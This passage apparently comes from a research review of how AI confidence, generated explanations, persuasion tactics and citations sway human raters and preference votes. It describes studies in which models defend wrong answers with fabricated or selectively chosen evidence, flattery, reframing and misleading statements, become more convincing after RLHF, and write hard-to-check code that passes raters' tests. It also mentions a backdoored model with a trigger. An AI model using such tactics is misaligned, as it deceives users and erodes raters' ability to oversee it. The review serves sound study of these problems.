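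Better sorting didn't lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matched wording let people recognize doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to replace them with better ones. A rater can lower a score without knowing the right answer, so matched wording could improve ratings even when it doesn't improve decisions.

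### When overstated confidence helps

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found a case in which overstated confidence helped people. Participants chose between two answers to a question, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then change their answer. The four tasks were dating a painting, identifying the city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm, and guessing someone's income level from census data. The researchers presented the advice as coming from an AI, but it was the average answer of earlier participants. The original confidence levels were roughly calibrated.

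For each task, the researchers recruited 50 Americans and randomly gave them either the original advice or a version that recommended the same answer with more confidence. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (Stanford HAI, 2022), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, gives the example of raising a stated 70% to 80% and reports a gain in final accuracy of about 2 to 6 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with British participants, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. With about 25 people in each group, the figures for single tasks are imprecise, but the gain was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from the two countries.

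People had been ignoring advice that was better than their own judgment, so paying it more attention made them more accurate. According to Stanford HAI, they seldom changed their answer when the stated confidence was 60% to 70%, but did so far more often when it was 80% to 90%.

A short calculation shows when this works. Let a be the accuracy of the advice and h the accuracy of the person alone. If the two agree, following the advice changes nothing. If they disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. The share of questions on which only the advice is right, minus the share on which only the person is right, equals a − h. So if a person follows the advice in an extra share s of disagreements, equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, then

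change in final accuracy = s × (a − h).

The table applies this to the four Stanford tasks and to the medical questions of Kim and colleagues, with s = 10 percentage points.

| Task | Person alone | Advice | Change in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | +2.6 points |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | +1.7 points |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | +0.5 points |
| Census | 70.1% | 78.1% | +0.8 points |
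| Medical questions | 74.2% | 50.0% | −2.4 points |

Vodrahalli and colleagues saw the same pattern, with larger gains on paintings and cities. In their simulations, the gain was 0.7 points with advice that was 75% accurate and 3.1 points with advice that was 85% accurate.

The medical questions show how the effect reverses. People without the system's answers searched the internet for 92.9% of questions, while those with plain answers did so for 19.1%. The system's answer largely replaced a search that would have been more accurate. Comparing the two groups suggests that when people would otherwise have disagreed with the system, they followed it about half the time, whether it was wrong (49%) or right (48%). Making the answers sound more confident would have reduced people's accuracy further.

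The Stanford participants also knew that the advice was about 80% accurate, whereas someone reading a language model's answer usually has no such figure. They saw a mark on a scale rather than an argument. They had no chance to learn over time that the confidence was inflated, and Vodrahalli and colleagues note that people might adapt. The researchers say their method is not yet suitable for practical use, partly because it can mislead people.

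Overstated confidence can make ratings worse even where it improves decisions. For the paintings, if people's own errors are unrelated to errors in the advice, 63.7% of people would correctly disagree with wrong advice and 36.3% would mistakenly disagree with correct advice. Following the advice in 10 points more of these disagreements therefore raises acceptance of wrong advice by 6.4 points and acceptance of correct advice by 3.6 points. Final accuracy improves because the advice is right nine times out of ten, but discrimination, the gap between the two acceptance rates, falls by 2.7 points. If a developer trained a model on these people's verdicts, the push towards correct answers would be weaker than before, although each person was making better decisions.

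## Experiments that add an explanation to a wrong answer

Language models usually give reasons along with their answers. To measure how much those reasons sway people, researchers compare people's judgments of the same answer with and without a generated explanation, separately for right and wrong answers.

The result also depends on what people see in the version without an explanation. If they see the model's answer, the difference comes from the explanation alone. If they see only the question, the difference also includes the effect of learning the model's answer.

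### Explanations and search results

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a collection whose contributors had used Wikipedia to write statements that would fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

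The researchers divided the people into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claim. Another saw ten Wikipedia passages a search program had picked for the claim. A third read a short ChatGPT explanation of whether the claim was true, based on the same passages. A fourth saw both the passages and the explanation, and the last read two explanations, one for the claim and one against it.

People were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with the search results and 74% with the explanation. They took about 1 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the search results. But ChatGPT's verdict was right on only 78% of the claims, and its effect on people depended heavily on whether it was right.

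The table restates the results as agreement with ChatGPT. Each claim is either true or false, so anyone who misjudges a claim that ChatGPT also misjudged has agreed with ChatGPT, even without seeing its verdict.

| What people saw | Agreed with right verdicts | Agreed with wrong verdicts | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| Search results | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
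| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| Explanation and search results | 87% | 57% | 30 points |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 44% | 29 points |

The explanation raised agreement with wrong verdicts by 14 points and with right ones by 26, so it helped on balance. Search results were better at helping raters tell right verdicts from wrong ones, because they raised agreement only with right verdicts. The figures for wrong verdicts are imprecise, since each is based on only about 70 judgments.

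People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, though some of those quotes were wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. Those who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

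### Reasons without the effect of the verdict

The people who read one-sided explanations also learned ChatGPT's verdict, so Si and colleagues could not tell how much of the effect came from the reasons rather than the verdict. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. Its 589 American participants each rated 20 news headlines on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's feedback and could revise the rating. About half saw only a verdict, such as "This is TRUE", and the rest also saw an explanation for it written by GPT-3.

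About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported it with a campaign name and a national bus tour that would stop in Raleigh. The researchers generated several explanations for each verdict and kept the best ones, so they tested deception at nearly its strongest. Honest and deceptive explanations did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

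A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding the explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Most of the effect came from the verdict, but the explanation made it more than 40% larger.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They suggest false explanations may be more novel or emotional. Another possibility is that people who already lean towards the truth have less room to move further that way, so an honest explanation could be just as convincing and still change their rating less.

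The logic of an explanation mattered too. Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its verdict would follow from it, assuming the explanation was true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was invalid than when it was valid, a difference about as large as the increase in belief that explanations had produced. For true headlines, the difference was not statistically significant. More reflective people were not significantly better protected, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation.

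An earlier version of the work, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also covers trivia questions, for a total of 1,192 participants. Its trivia results need caution because one example labels as true the statement that a plane's black box is black, and labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange, although flight recorders are orange. The main results don't depend on this example.

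### Explanations in good faith

Danry and colleagues deliberately made half of the verdicts wrong. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, instead had GPT-4o explain its own predictions. Participants read a short table of facts about a person and judged whether that person earned more than a certain income or, for students, would pass a course. GPT-4o was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the instructions.

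The 320 participants saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After each of their 20 judgments, they learned whether they had been right, feedback that raters of language models seldom get.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. People followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar but weaker effect, and extreme ones, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, had less effect still. The type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the model.

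Relying more on a model that is usually right should make people more accurate, unless the increase is mainly in reliance on its mistakes. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time. Following its right predictions one percentage point more often adds 0.7 points to a person's accuracy, and following its wrong ones one point more often subtracts 0.3. Accuracy stays the same only if reliance on wrong predictions rises more than twice as much as reliance on right ones. An exploratory analysis found this kind of pattern, with much of the increase coming from cases where the model was wrong.

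People also took longest to decide after the extremely persuasive explanations. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the model when they saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive one, though this difference could be due to chance. A model that argues over several turns might have a different effect from these single explanations.

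### Questions that raters can judge for themselves

Si and colleagues asked about baseball records and planetary facts that few people know, but Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, used questions that need only common sense. One asks where a person without a car might go to listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is the bedroom. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from two standard collections and used the correct answer and one wrong answer for each.

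GPT-4o wrote an argument for each answer and an argument against it. For instance, it argued against the bedroom by saying that many people share one, so it may not be private. Participants rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, which gave 3,000 ratings. The ratings without any argument came from an earlier study. The table averages the results for the two collections.

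| Arguments shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Arguing for an answer made it seem more plausible if it was wrong and less plausible if it was correct. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect others to say no more than they need to, so an argument for something obvious may create doubt about it. The largest change came from arguments against correct answers, which lowered their ratings by 1.2 points on average. An argument's length had almost no relation to how much it changed the ratings.

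Part of the change may be reasonable. A dropped glass can bounce if it lands on a trampoline, and someone who hadn't thought of that might fairly rate "it bounces" a little higher. But the gap between ratings of correct and wrong answers shrank in every condition, which would make it harder for a rater to pick the right one. The ratings without arguments came from a separate round of data collection, which weakens the comparison.

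Replacing the raters with model judges would not solve the problem. When Palta and colleagues gave the same task to 17 language models, an argument for a wrong answer raised the models' ratings by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, about twice as much as it raised people's.

### Agreement with a misconception or a correction

Raters in a preference vote often see a good argument for each of two opposing answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) set up this choice with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains. A user states a misconception and asks for comments. One answer agrees with the user, and the other corrects the misconception and explains why it is wrong.

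To make the agreeing answers as convincing as possible, the researchers had a model from the AI company Anthropic write 4,096 versions of each and used a reward model to pick the best. Five crowdworkers voted on each pair without internet access. They did not hold the misconceptions, so the experiment tested whether they could tell a true answer from a false one when both were well argued.

People generally preferred the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers ranked difficulty by the probability Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. They acknowledge that some of the statements may be true, which could have made the votes look less accurate than they were.

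The paper reports results for the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. Anthropic had trained this reward model partly on people's votes and partly on AI judgments. It scored a well-argued answer that agreed with the user's misconception higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but they still lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

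Later work studies models that support the user's own views. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes experiments in which people rated agreeable answers higher in quality and were more willing to use them again, even though these answers made them more extreme and more certain. Evidence from preference votes is more mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of these votes and found that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. It concludes that preference votes can reward agreement in some contexts but do not consistently reward flattery.

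### When an explanation is worth having

Whether explanations make people more accurate depends on how often the model is right. If a is the model's accuracy, g the gain in people's accuracy when it is right and l the loss when it is wrong, then

change in people's accuracy = a × g − (1 − a) × l.

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT's explanations raised people's accuracy by 26 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong, compared with no help. The explanations therefore helped overall if ChatGPT was right more than 35% of the time. Compared with search results, they gained only 8 points and lost 19, so ChatGPT had to be right about 70% of the time. It was right 78% of the time with the Wikipedia passages, but only 59.5% without them. If people had reacted the same way to those less accurate explanations, they would have done better with the search results.

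The content of the explanation probably matters too. ChatGPT's explanations contained facts from Wikipedia that most readers didn't know. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, GPT-4o's explanations were based on the table of facts that participants already had, and they increased reliance without increasing accuracy. The two experiments differ in other ways, but an explanation that adds no evidence gives the reader little to check and may still make the prediction seem better supported.

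Showing arguments for both sides makes people less likely to accept wrong answers, but also less likely to accept right ones. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, it lowered agreement with wrong verdicts from 65% to 44% and with right ones from 87% to 73%. By the same calculation, people would do better with both sides than with one only if the model were right less than 60% of the time. Palta and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Raters found wrong answers about as plausible with both arguments as with none, but rated correct answers 0.7 points lower.

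People who read both of ChatGPT's explanations mostly decided by judging which was stronger. It also helped that ChatGPT sometimes said a claim was true even when told to argue that it was false. About 27% of the reasons people gave were that both explanations had reached the same answer. A model that always argued its assigned side would not give readers this clue, so they would have to rely on the true side being easier to defend.

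## The tactics language models use to defend wrong answers

A model defending a wrong answer usually has most of the evidence against it, so it has to make the answer look right by other means. Researchers have catalogued these tactics, mostly by counting how often each one occurs. Few have tried the harder task of finding out which tactics change people's minds.

### How researchers identify tactics

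Researchers usually start with a coding scheme that lists and defines the tactics. Coders, either people or language models, read every text and mark the tactics they find. Two or more coders independently mark some of the same texts so the researchers can check how well they agree. If the researchers also know how people reacted to each text, they can test whether people changed their minds more often when a tactic was present.

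Simple agreement can make coders look better than they are, because two coders who hardly ever mark a rare tactic will agree about nearly every text. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between coders, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, two people read 140 conversations and marked whether the side doing the persuading gave up. They agreed on 96% of the conversations, but kappa was only 0.48 because chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement.

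Language models can label thousands of texts cheaply, but researchers need to check the labels against human ones. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used a model to label 41 tactics in conversations about giving to charity. When the tactics were grouped into three broad categories, the model's labels matched human ones with a kappa of 0.507. An expert who reviewed 100 of the model's labels accepted 84, but this was an easier test because the expert saw the model's label first. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* also used this easier kind of test, in which doctoral students reviewed a model's verdicts on 11 tactics and agreed with 95% of them.

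In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), model coders generally agreed with one another less than human coders did, especially on tactics that take judgment to recognize, such as embellishment. The researchers counted a tactic only when every model coder marked it. This rule removes doubtful labels but probably misses some real cases.

### Explanations that models wrote on request

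Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, asked commercial models to defend wrong answers to 500 commonsense multiple-choice questions. For each question, they picked an answer they considered only slightly worse than the correct one. They told the models to convince an audience that this answer was definitely correct, to explain why the other options were wrong, and not to admit that any of those options was possible.

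For one question about what the government sometimes has too much of, the options included "trouble" and "control". GPT-3.5 Turbo defended "trouble", the second-best answer, by pointing out that governments face conflicts and challenges. This is true, but it doesn't show that "trouble" is a better answer than "control".

Three crowdworkers rated each wrong answer before and after reading the model's explanation, choosing 1 (another answer is obviously better), 3 (another answer is about as good) or 5 (this answer is obviously the best). The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5 Turbo's. All three increases were statistically significant. On average, raters thought GPT-4's wrong answers were about as good as another option before reading its explanations, and leaned slightly towards them afterwards.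 They also gave those explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness.

Raters' scores before they saw an explanation can't depend on which model wrote it, yet these scores differ by up to 0.78 points between the three models. If the raters saw the same questions each time, the groups of raters differed by more than GPT-4's explanations changed the ratings. The increase for each model is therefore more trustworthy than the comparison between models. Ajwani and colleagues also report poor agreement among raters. Because the models explained only wrong answers, the experiment can't show whether explanations make raters worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as the arguments did in the experiment by Palta and colleagues.

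The researchers also used 600 inference problems, which ask whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The models had to argue for "neutral" when the correct label was entailment or contradiction. In one problem, the first sentence describes two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water, and the second says that two boys are throwing pebbles into water. The second follows from the first, but GPT-4 defended "neutral" by arguing that the second sentence leaves out the clothes and the path.

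GPT-4 Turbo then labeled which of ten tactics each explanation used. The table gives the share of explanations that used each tactic, averaged over the three models.

| Tactic | Commonsense questions | Inference problems |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the answer favourably with the others | 84% | 28% |
| Selecting evidence that supports the answer | 72% | 52% |
| Presenting only the facts that fit | 69% | 49% |
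| Reframing the question | 53% | 94% |
| Expressing high confidence | 47% | 67% |
| Building a detailed scenario | 41% | 19% |
| Logical fallacies | 16% | 10% |
| Appeal to authority | 4% | 1% |
| Complex chains of inference | 3% | 6% |
| Analogies | 2% | 2% |

The task itself accounts for some of these figures. The researchers told the models to claim certainty and to argue against the other options, which partly explains the confident wording and favourable comparison. The models also could hardly defend "neutral" for the two boys without changing what "neutral" means, which helps explain why reframing appeared in over 90% of the inference explanations. Ajwani and colleagues expect models to use the same tactics when explaining correct answers, but did not count how often they do.

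The figures also depend on the coding scheme. When the researchers repeated the coding with a list of 40 persuasion techniques, the closest category to reframing, "framing", applied to at most 9% of the inference explanations. The two categories may differ in meaning, but a reader who saw only the second set of results would not have guessed that reframing was so common.

Ajwani and colleagues also tested whether models defend wrong answers by finding an alternative line of reasoning. They represented each set of possible arguments as a tree, gave the model the path to one answer and asked for the path to another. When the trees were large and their steps had random names, every model failed except GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 failed on nearly half of the trees with six branches of six steps. They suggest that an explanation's wording can convince people even when the model can't handle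 its logical structure. This evidence is indirect, because defending a plausible answer to a commonsense question may not require anything like searching a tree.

### Arguments before and after training

The researchers in that experiment asked for misleading explanations. Wen and colleagues compared a model's arguments before and after RLHF, without instructing it to mislead, and found that raters approved its wrong answers more often after training. To find out why, they read the arguments and the raters' reasons for their verdicts.

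Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more relevant. In one case, both defended the same wrong answer about someone called Park. The rater who read the earlier version's evidence said it did not support the answer, while the rater who read the trained version's evidence thought it "directly states that Park's disguise was so good."

The trained model was also better at choosing real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. One question asked whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in a science-fiction story, are robots or an alien race. Both versions of the model wrongly chose the alien race. The rater of the earlier version noticed that the passage it quoted did not rule out robots. The trained version quoted passages about the Belphins' origin beyond the stars, and its rater wrote that it "provides the evidence needed". Robots can also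 come from beyond the stars, but the passages were real, so looking them up would not have exposed the mistake.

The trained model also argued more consistently. One rater complained that the earlier model explained at length why answer A was correct and then gave reasons for B. The trained model defended B, which was wrong, from beginning to end and convinced its rater. Consistency removes a clue that raters rely on. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the people who rejected ChatGPT's wrong explanations had most often noticed a contradiction.

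Some of the trained model's arguments contained a faulty step that was easy to miss. One question asked how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones, and the correct answer was that hybrid journals charge readers for part of their content. The trained model claimed instead that hybrid journals use "green" practices and full ones "gold". It argued that hybrid journals are green because they let authors pay to make an article free to read, and that full journals are gold because they only let authors pay for this. Payment by authors can't justify both labels, but the rater saw "reasonable logic". The earlier model called hybrid journals a mix of green and gold, and its rater pointed out that this contradicted the answer the model was defending.

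In programming, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more branches. In one example, the earlier model put the key step in a separate function, where the rater could easily find the mistake. The trained model used nested loops and conditions and no helper functions. The rater tested this program instead, and it passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

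The trained model's programs were also less likely to contain the errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one problem, the program had to work out whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The earlier model's program looked back at customers who might not exist, and the rater spotted this in the code. The trained model's program avoided this obvious error and passed all five of the rater's tests, but it was still wrong.

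The reward in programming depended only on passing the two easiest tests, so the hard-to-read code was probably a side effect of writing programs to pass simple tests, rather than something training rewarded for confusing people. It still made the raters' job harder. In question answering, the reward model read the arguments, so training could favour persuasive writing directly.

Wen and colleagues chose these examples by hand. They measured the structure of the programs but did not count tactics in the arguments. The examples therefore show what raters accepted, but not how often each tactic occurred or how much it contributed to the rise in approval.

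### Tactics in conversation

Jones and colleagues had participants discuss questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge with an adviser that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The researchers told the models that they could make false claims.

The researchers tried out 50 candidate tactics on 140 of the 3,563 conversations from the four experiments, then reduced them to 14 categories covering both the adviser's tactics and the participant's replies. The two human coders reached kappas between 0.48 and 0.86 on every category except misleading statements, where kappa was 0.36. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human coders about as well as they agreed with each other, and it then coded all the conversations. The trial conversations all came from the third experiment,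 so nobody checked the coding of conversations in which GPT-5 or a human was the adviser.

Models made false statements in 94% of conversations when defending a wrong answer and 7% when defending a right one. They made misleading statements in 68% and 5%, respectively. These gaps are partly due to the definitions, since repeating the assigned wrong answer counted as a false statement and urging someone to choose it as a misleading one. Models defending wrong answers also used less mathematics, appealed less to general principles and more often acknowledged the other person's point before disagreeing.

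Paltering is misleading someone with statements that are literally true. It would be a good way to defend a wrong answer, since a rater who checks each statement finds nothing false. But Jones and colleagues found misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 conversations, or 1.4%. This may be an undercount, because coders agreed poorly on what was misleading.

Some wrong answers were too hard to defend. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, so the jar is half full on day 9. Models assigned to argue for day 5 gave up in 54% of conversations. Across all questions, models gave up in 8% of conversations when defending a wrong answer and in one of 1,467 when defending a right one. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, though by then the researchers had dropped the sourdough question and five others.

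### Tactics that went with success

Jones and colleagues then tested whether participants who at first disagreed with the model adopted its answer more often when it used a given tactic. They controlled for whether the answer was right, how confident the participant had been, and which experiment the conversation came from.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio above 1 means that success was more likely when the model used the tactic. For example, if a model persuades 70% of people without a tactic, an odds ratio of 1.55 means it persuades 78% with the tactic, and an odds ratio of 0.39 means it persuades 48%.

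| Tactic | Share of models' conversations | Odds ratio, tactic considered alone | Odds ratio, tactics considered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 33% | 1.55 | 1.83 |
| Misleading statements | 37% | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| Appeal to authority | 7% | 0.56 | Not significant |
| Acknowledging the other person's point | 57% | 0.39 | Not significant |

These figures are associations, and participants' reactions could have prompted the tactics rather than resulted from them. The coding instructions give "you're spot on!" as an example of flattery, and a model might well write that to someone who has just accepted its answer. A phrase such as "I see why you'd think that, but" is a natural reply to someone who is resisting, so it may mark conversations in which the model was already failing to persuade. The last column fits this explanation, since neither authority nor acknowledgement was still significantly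 linked to failure once the analysis also controlled for how much the participant disagreed and asked probing questions.

To help distinguish tactics that caused the model's success from tactics that were responses to participants, Jones and colleagues also coded the model's first message by itself, since nothing participants wrote later could have influenced it. Participants always wrote first, so this analysis controlled for the length of their opening message, whether it was a question or a statement, and whether it disagreed or probed. Flattery was the only tactic that still predicted success, with an odds ratio of 2.49, which would raise a success rate of 70% to 85%.

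This is stronger evidence than the other two analyses provide, but it isn't conclusive. A participant who was already wavering might have written a friendlier or more tentative opening, which could both draw a compliment from the model and make agreement more likely. Jones and colleagues say that only an experiment that assigns the tactics at random could firmly establish the effect. Persuasion also doesn't require flattery. GPT-5 used it in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, yet participants ended up choosing GPT-5's assigned answer 83% of the time, a figure that includes those who had agreed from the start.

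The link between misleading statements and success may also be overstated. The model coder read whole conversations, including any point where the participant gave in, so it might have been more likely to label successful arguments as misleading.

### Frequent tactics and effective ones

A common tactic is not necessarily persuasive, since models may use it because the task calls for it or because they write that way about everything. The table shows how often models use the main tactics and the evidence that they work. Where there are two figures for explanations, the first is for commonsense questions and the second is for inference problems.

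| Tactic | How often models used it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reframing the question | 53% and 94% of explanations | None for this tactic by itself |
| Selecting evidence | 72% and 52% of explanations | Raters' comments collected by Wen and colleagues |
| False statements | 94% of conversations in which models defended wrong answers | Raters' comments collected by Wen and colleagues; no significant link in Jones and colleagues |
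| Confident wording | 47% and 67% of explanations | Raters overlooked more errors in assertive answers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues |
| Flattery | 33% of conversations | Link with success in all three analyses by Jones and colleagues |
| Appeal to authority | 4% and 1% of explanations; 7% of conversations | Link with failure, which disappears when the tactics are considered together |

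Models made false statements in almost every conversation in which they defended a wrong answer. This leaves very few conversations without false statements for comparison, so the lack of a link between false statements and raters' approval is weak evidence that they don't work.

The lists differ largely because the tasks did. When Ajwani and colleagues used the longer list of techniques, their coder found compliments in at most 2% of explanations and false information in at most 4%. A model that writes a single explanation for a general audience has no particular person to compliment, and it can defend a second-best commonsense answer with true but selective facts. The questions in the conversations had strictly right and wrong answers, so a model defending a wrong one soon had to say something false. Acknowledging the other side was common in conversation, but the instructions for the written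 explanations discouraged it.

Experiments that instruct a model to defend a wrong answer show what it can write, but not that a model trained on raters' approval will write the same things. Jones and colleagues note that advisers might be more persuasive when their errors are accidental. Among these researchers, only Wen and colleagues observed misleading arguments becoming more convincing through training for approval. They found no single new tactic in question answering. The model already fabricated evidence before training, and it did so more convincingly afterwards.

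The form of the reward may affect which tactics a model learns. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* lists false information, misrepresentation and impersonating an authority among the tactics its models used most. Those models were learning to change people's beliefs rather than to win a rater's approval. Appeals to authority were rare in both experiments with instructed models.

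Wen and colleagues also tested whether a detector developed on deliberately misleading models, which reads a model's internal activity, would work on their model trained with RLHF. The detector had almost perfectly identified (AUC 0.993) flawed programs from a model that other researchers had trained to write them whenever a certain trigger appeared. It did little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF model.

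## Citations in preference votes

Many language models now search the web while they answer and link their claims to pages they found. A citation lets a rater check a claim, but it can also make the claim look reliable to a rater who never opens the page. Whether citations help wrong answers win approval depends partly on how often the cited pages fail to support the claims and whether raters notice.

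### Citations without support

A cited page may not exist, may contradict the claim, or may simply say nothing that supports it.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined about 221,000 links that commercial systems had cited. Between 3% and 13% probably never existed, since the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no record of them. Between 5% and 18% did not open, including pages that had once existed. Deep research agents, which search at length before writing a report, cited more pages than ordinary search-based models and invented links at a higher rate. When models could use a link-checking tool, fewer than 1% of their links failed to open.

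Citations that contradict the answer are rarer. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, so a model that relied on memory would give an outdated answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own web search, cited a page that contradicted its answer in 2.6% of graded answers. When the researchers gave seven model configurations identical search results, the rate ranged from 1.0% to 9.4%. Models often answered from the short extracts that a search engine displays. When they opened no page, 6.4% of their answers had a contradicting citation, compared with 2.3% when they cited a page they had opened.

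On questions that asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations in outdated answers led to pages that contradicted the claim, compared with only 6 of the 694 in current answers. A rater who opened the cited pages would therefore have caught most of the outdated answers. In one exception, Luna wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him, and cited an outdated article on the company's own site. A rater who followed that link could easily have approved the answer.

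The most common fault is that a cited page exists but doesn't support the sentence citing it. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites to ten search-based models and downloaded the pages they cited. They used a model to compare 761,495 citing sentences with their sources, and it classified 30.6% as misrepresenting the source, usually by claiming something the source did not contain. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across the ten models. The study also found that 27.1% of citations led to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Depending on the model, between 71% and 96% of answers had at least one faulty citation.

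The judge agreed well with human annotators, with a kappa of at least 0.79 on each kind of judgment. But the researchers could retrieve the pages for only 63% of citations. They consider their rates conservative because the missing pages were mostly forums, which are more likely to be unsuitable sources. That argument is weaker for misrepresentation, since a partly captured page could make a supported claim look unsupported.

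An answer can also be right even if its citations don't support it. All ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately, while Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs and misrepresented them in 80% to 100% of their citations. Raters who prefer well-cited answers may therefore be rewarding apparent support without learning much about whether the answer is right.

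### Votes on search-based models

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how citations relate to preference votes. On their website, anyone could ask a question, read answers from two anonymous search-based models side by side and vote for the better one. Between March 18 and May 8, 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, covering 13 models. Raters judged answers to their own questions, so they knew what the questions were for. But the votes record preference, and the researchers did not treat the winning answer as correct.

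To check whether citations supported the claims, the researchers analysed about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight kinds of request. A language model split each answer into claims and the pages cited for them. The researchers downloaded the pages, and the model labelled each one as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Human experts checked some of the labels. The "irrelevant" cases included invented connections, sources on a related topic and claims that departed slightly from what the source said.

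Next, the researchers added the counts of each label to the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that reward models also use to predict votes:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + β × d).

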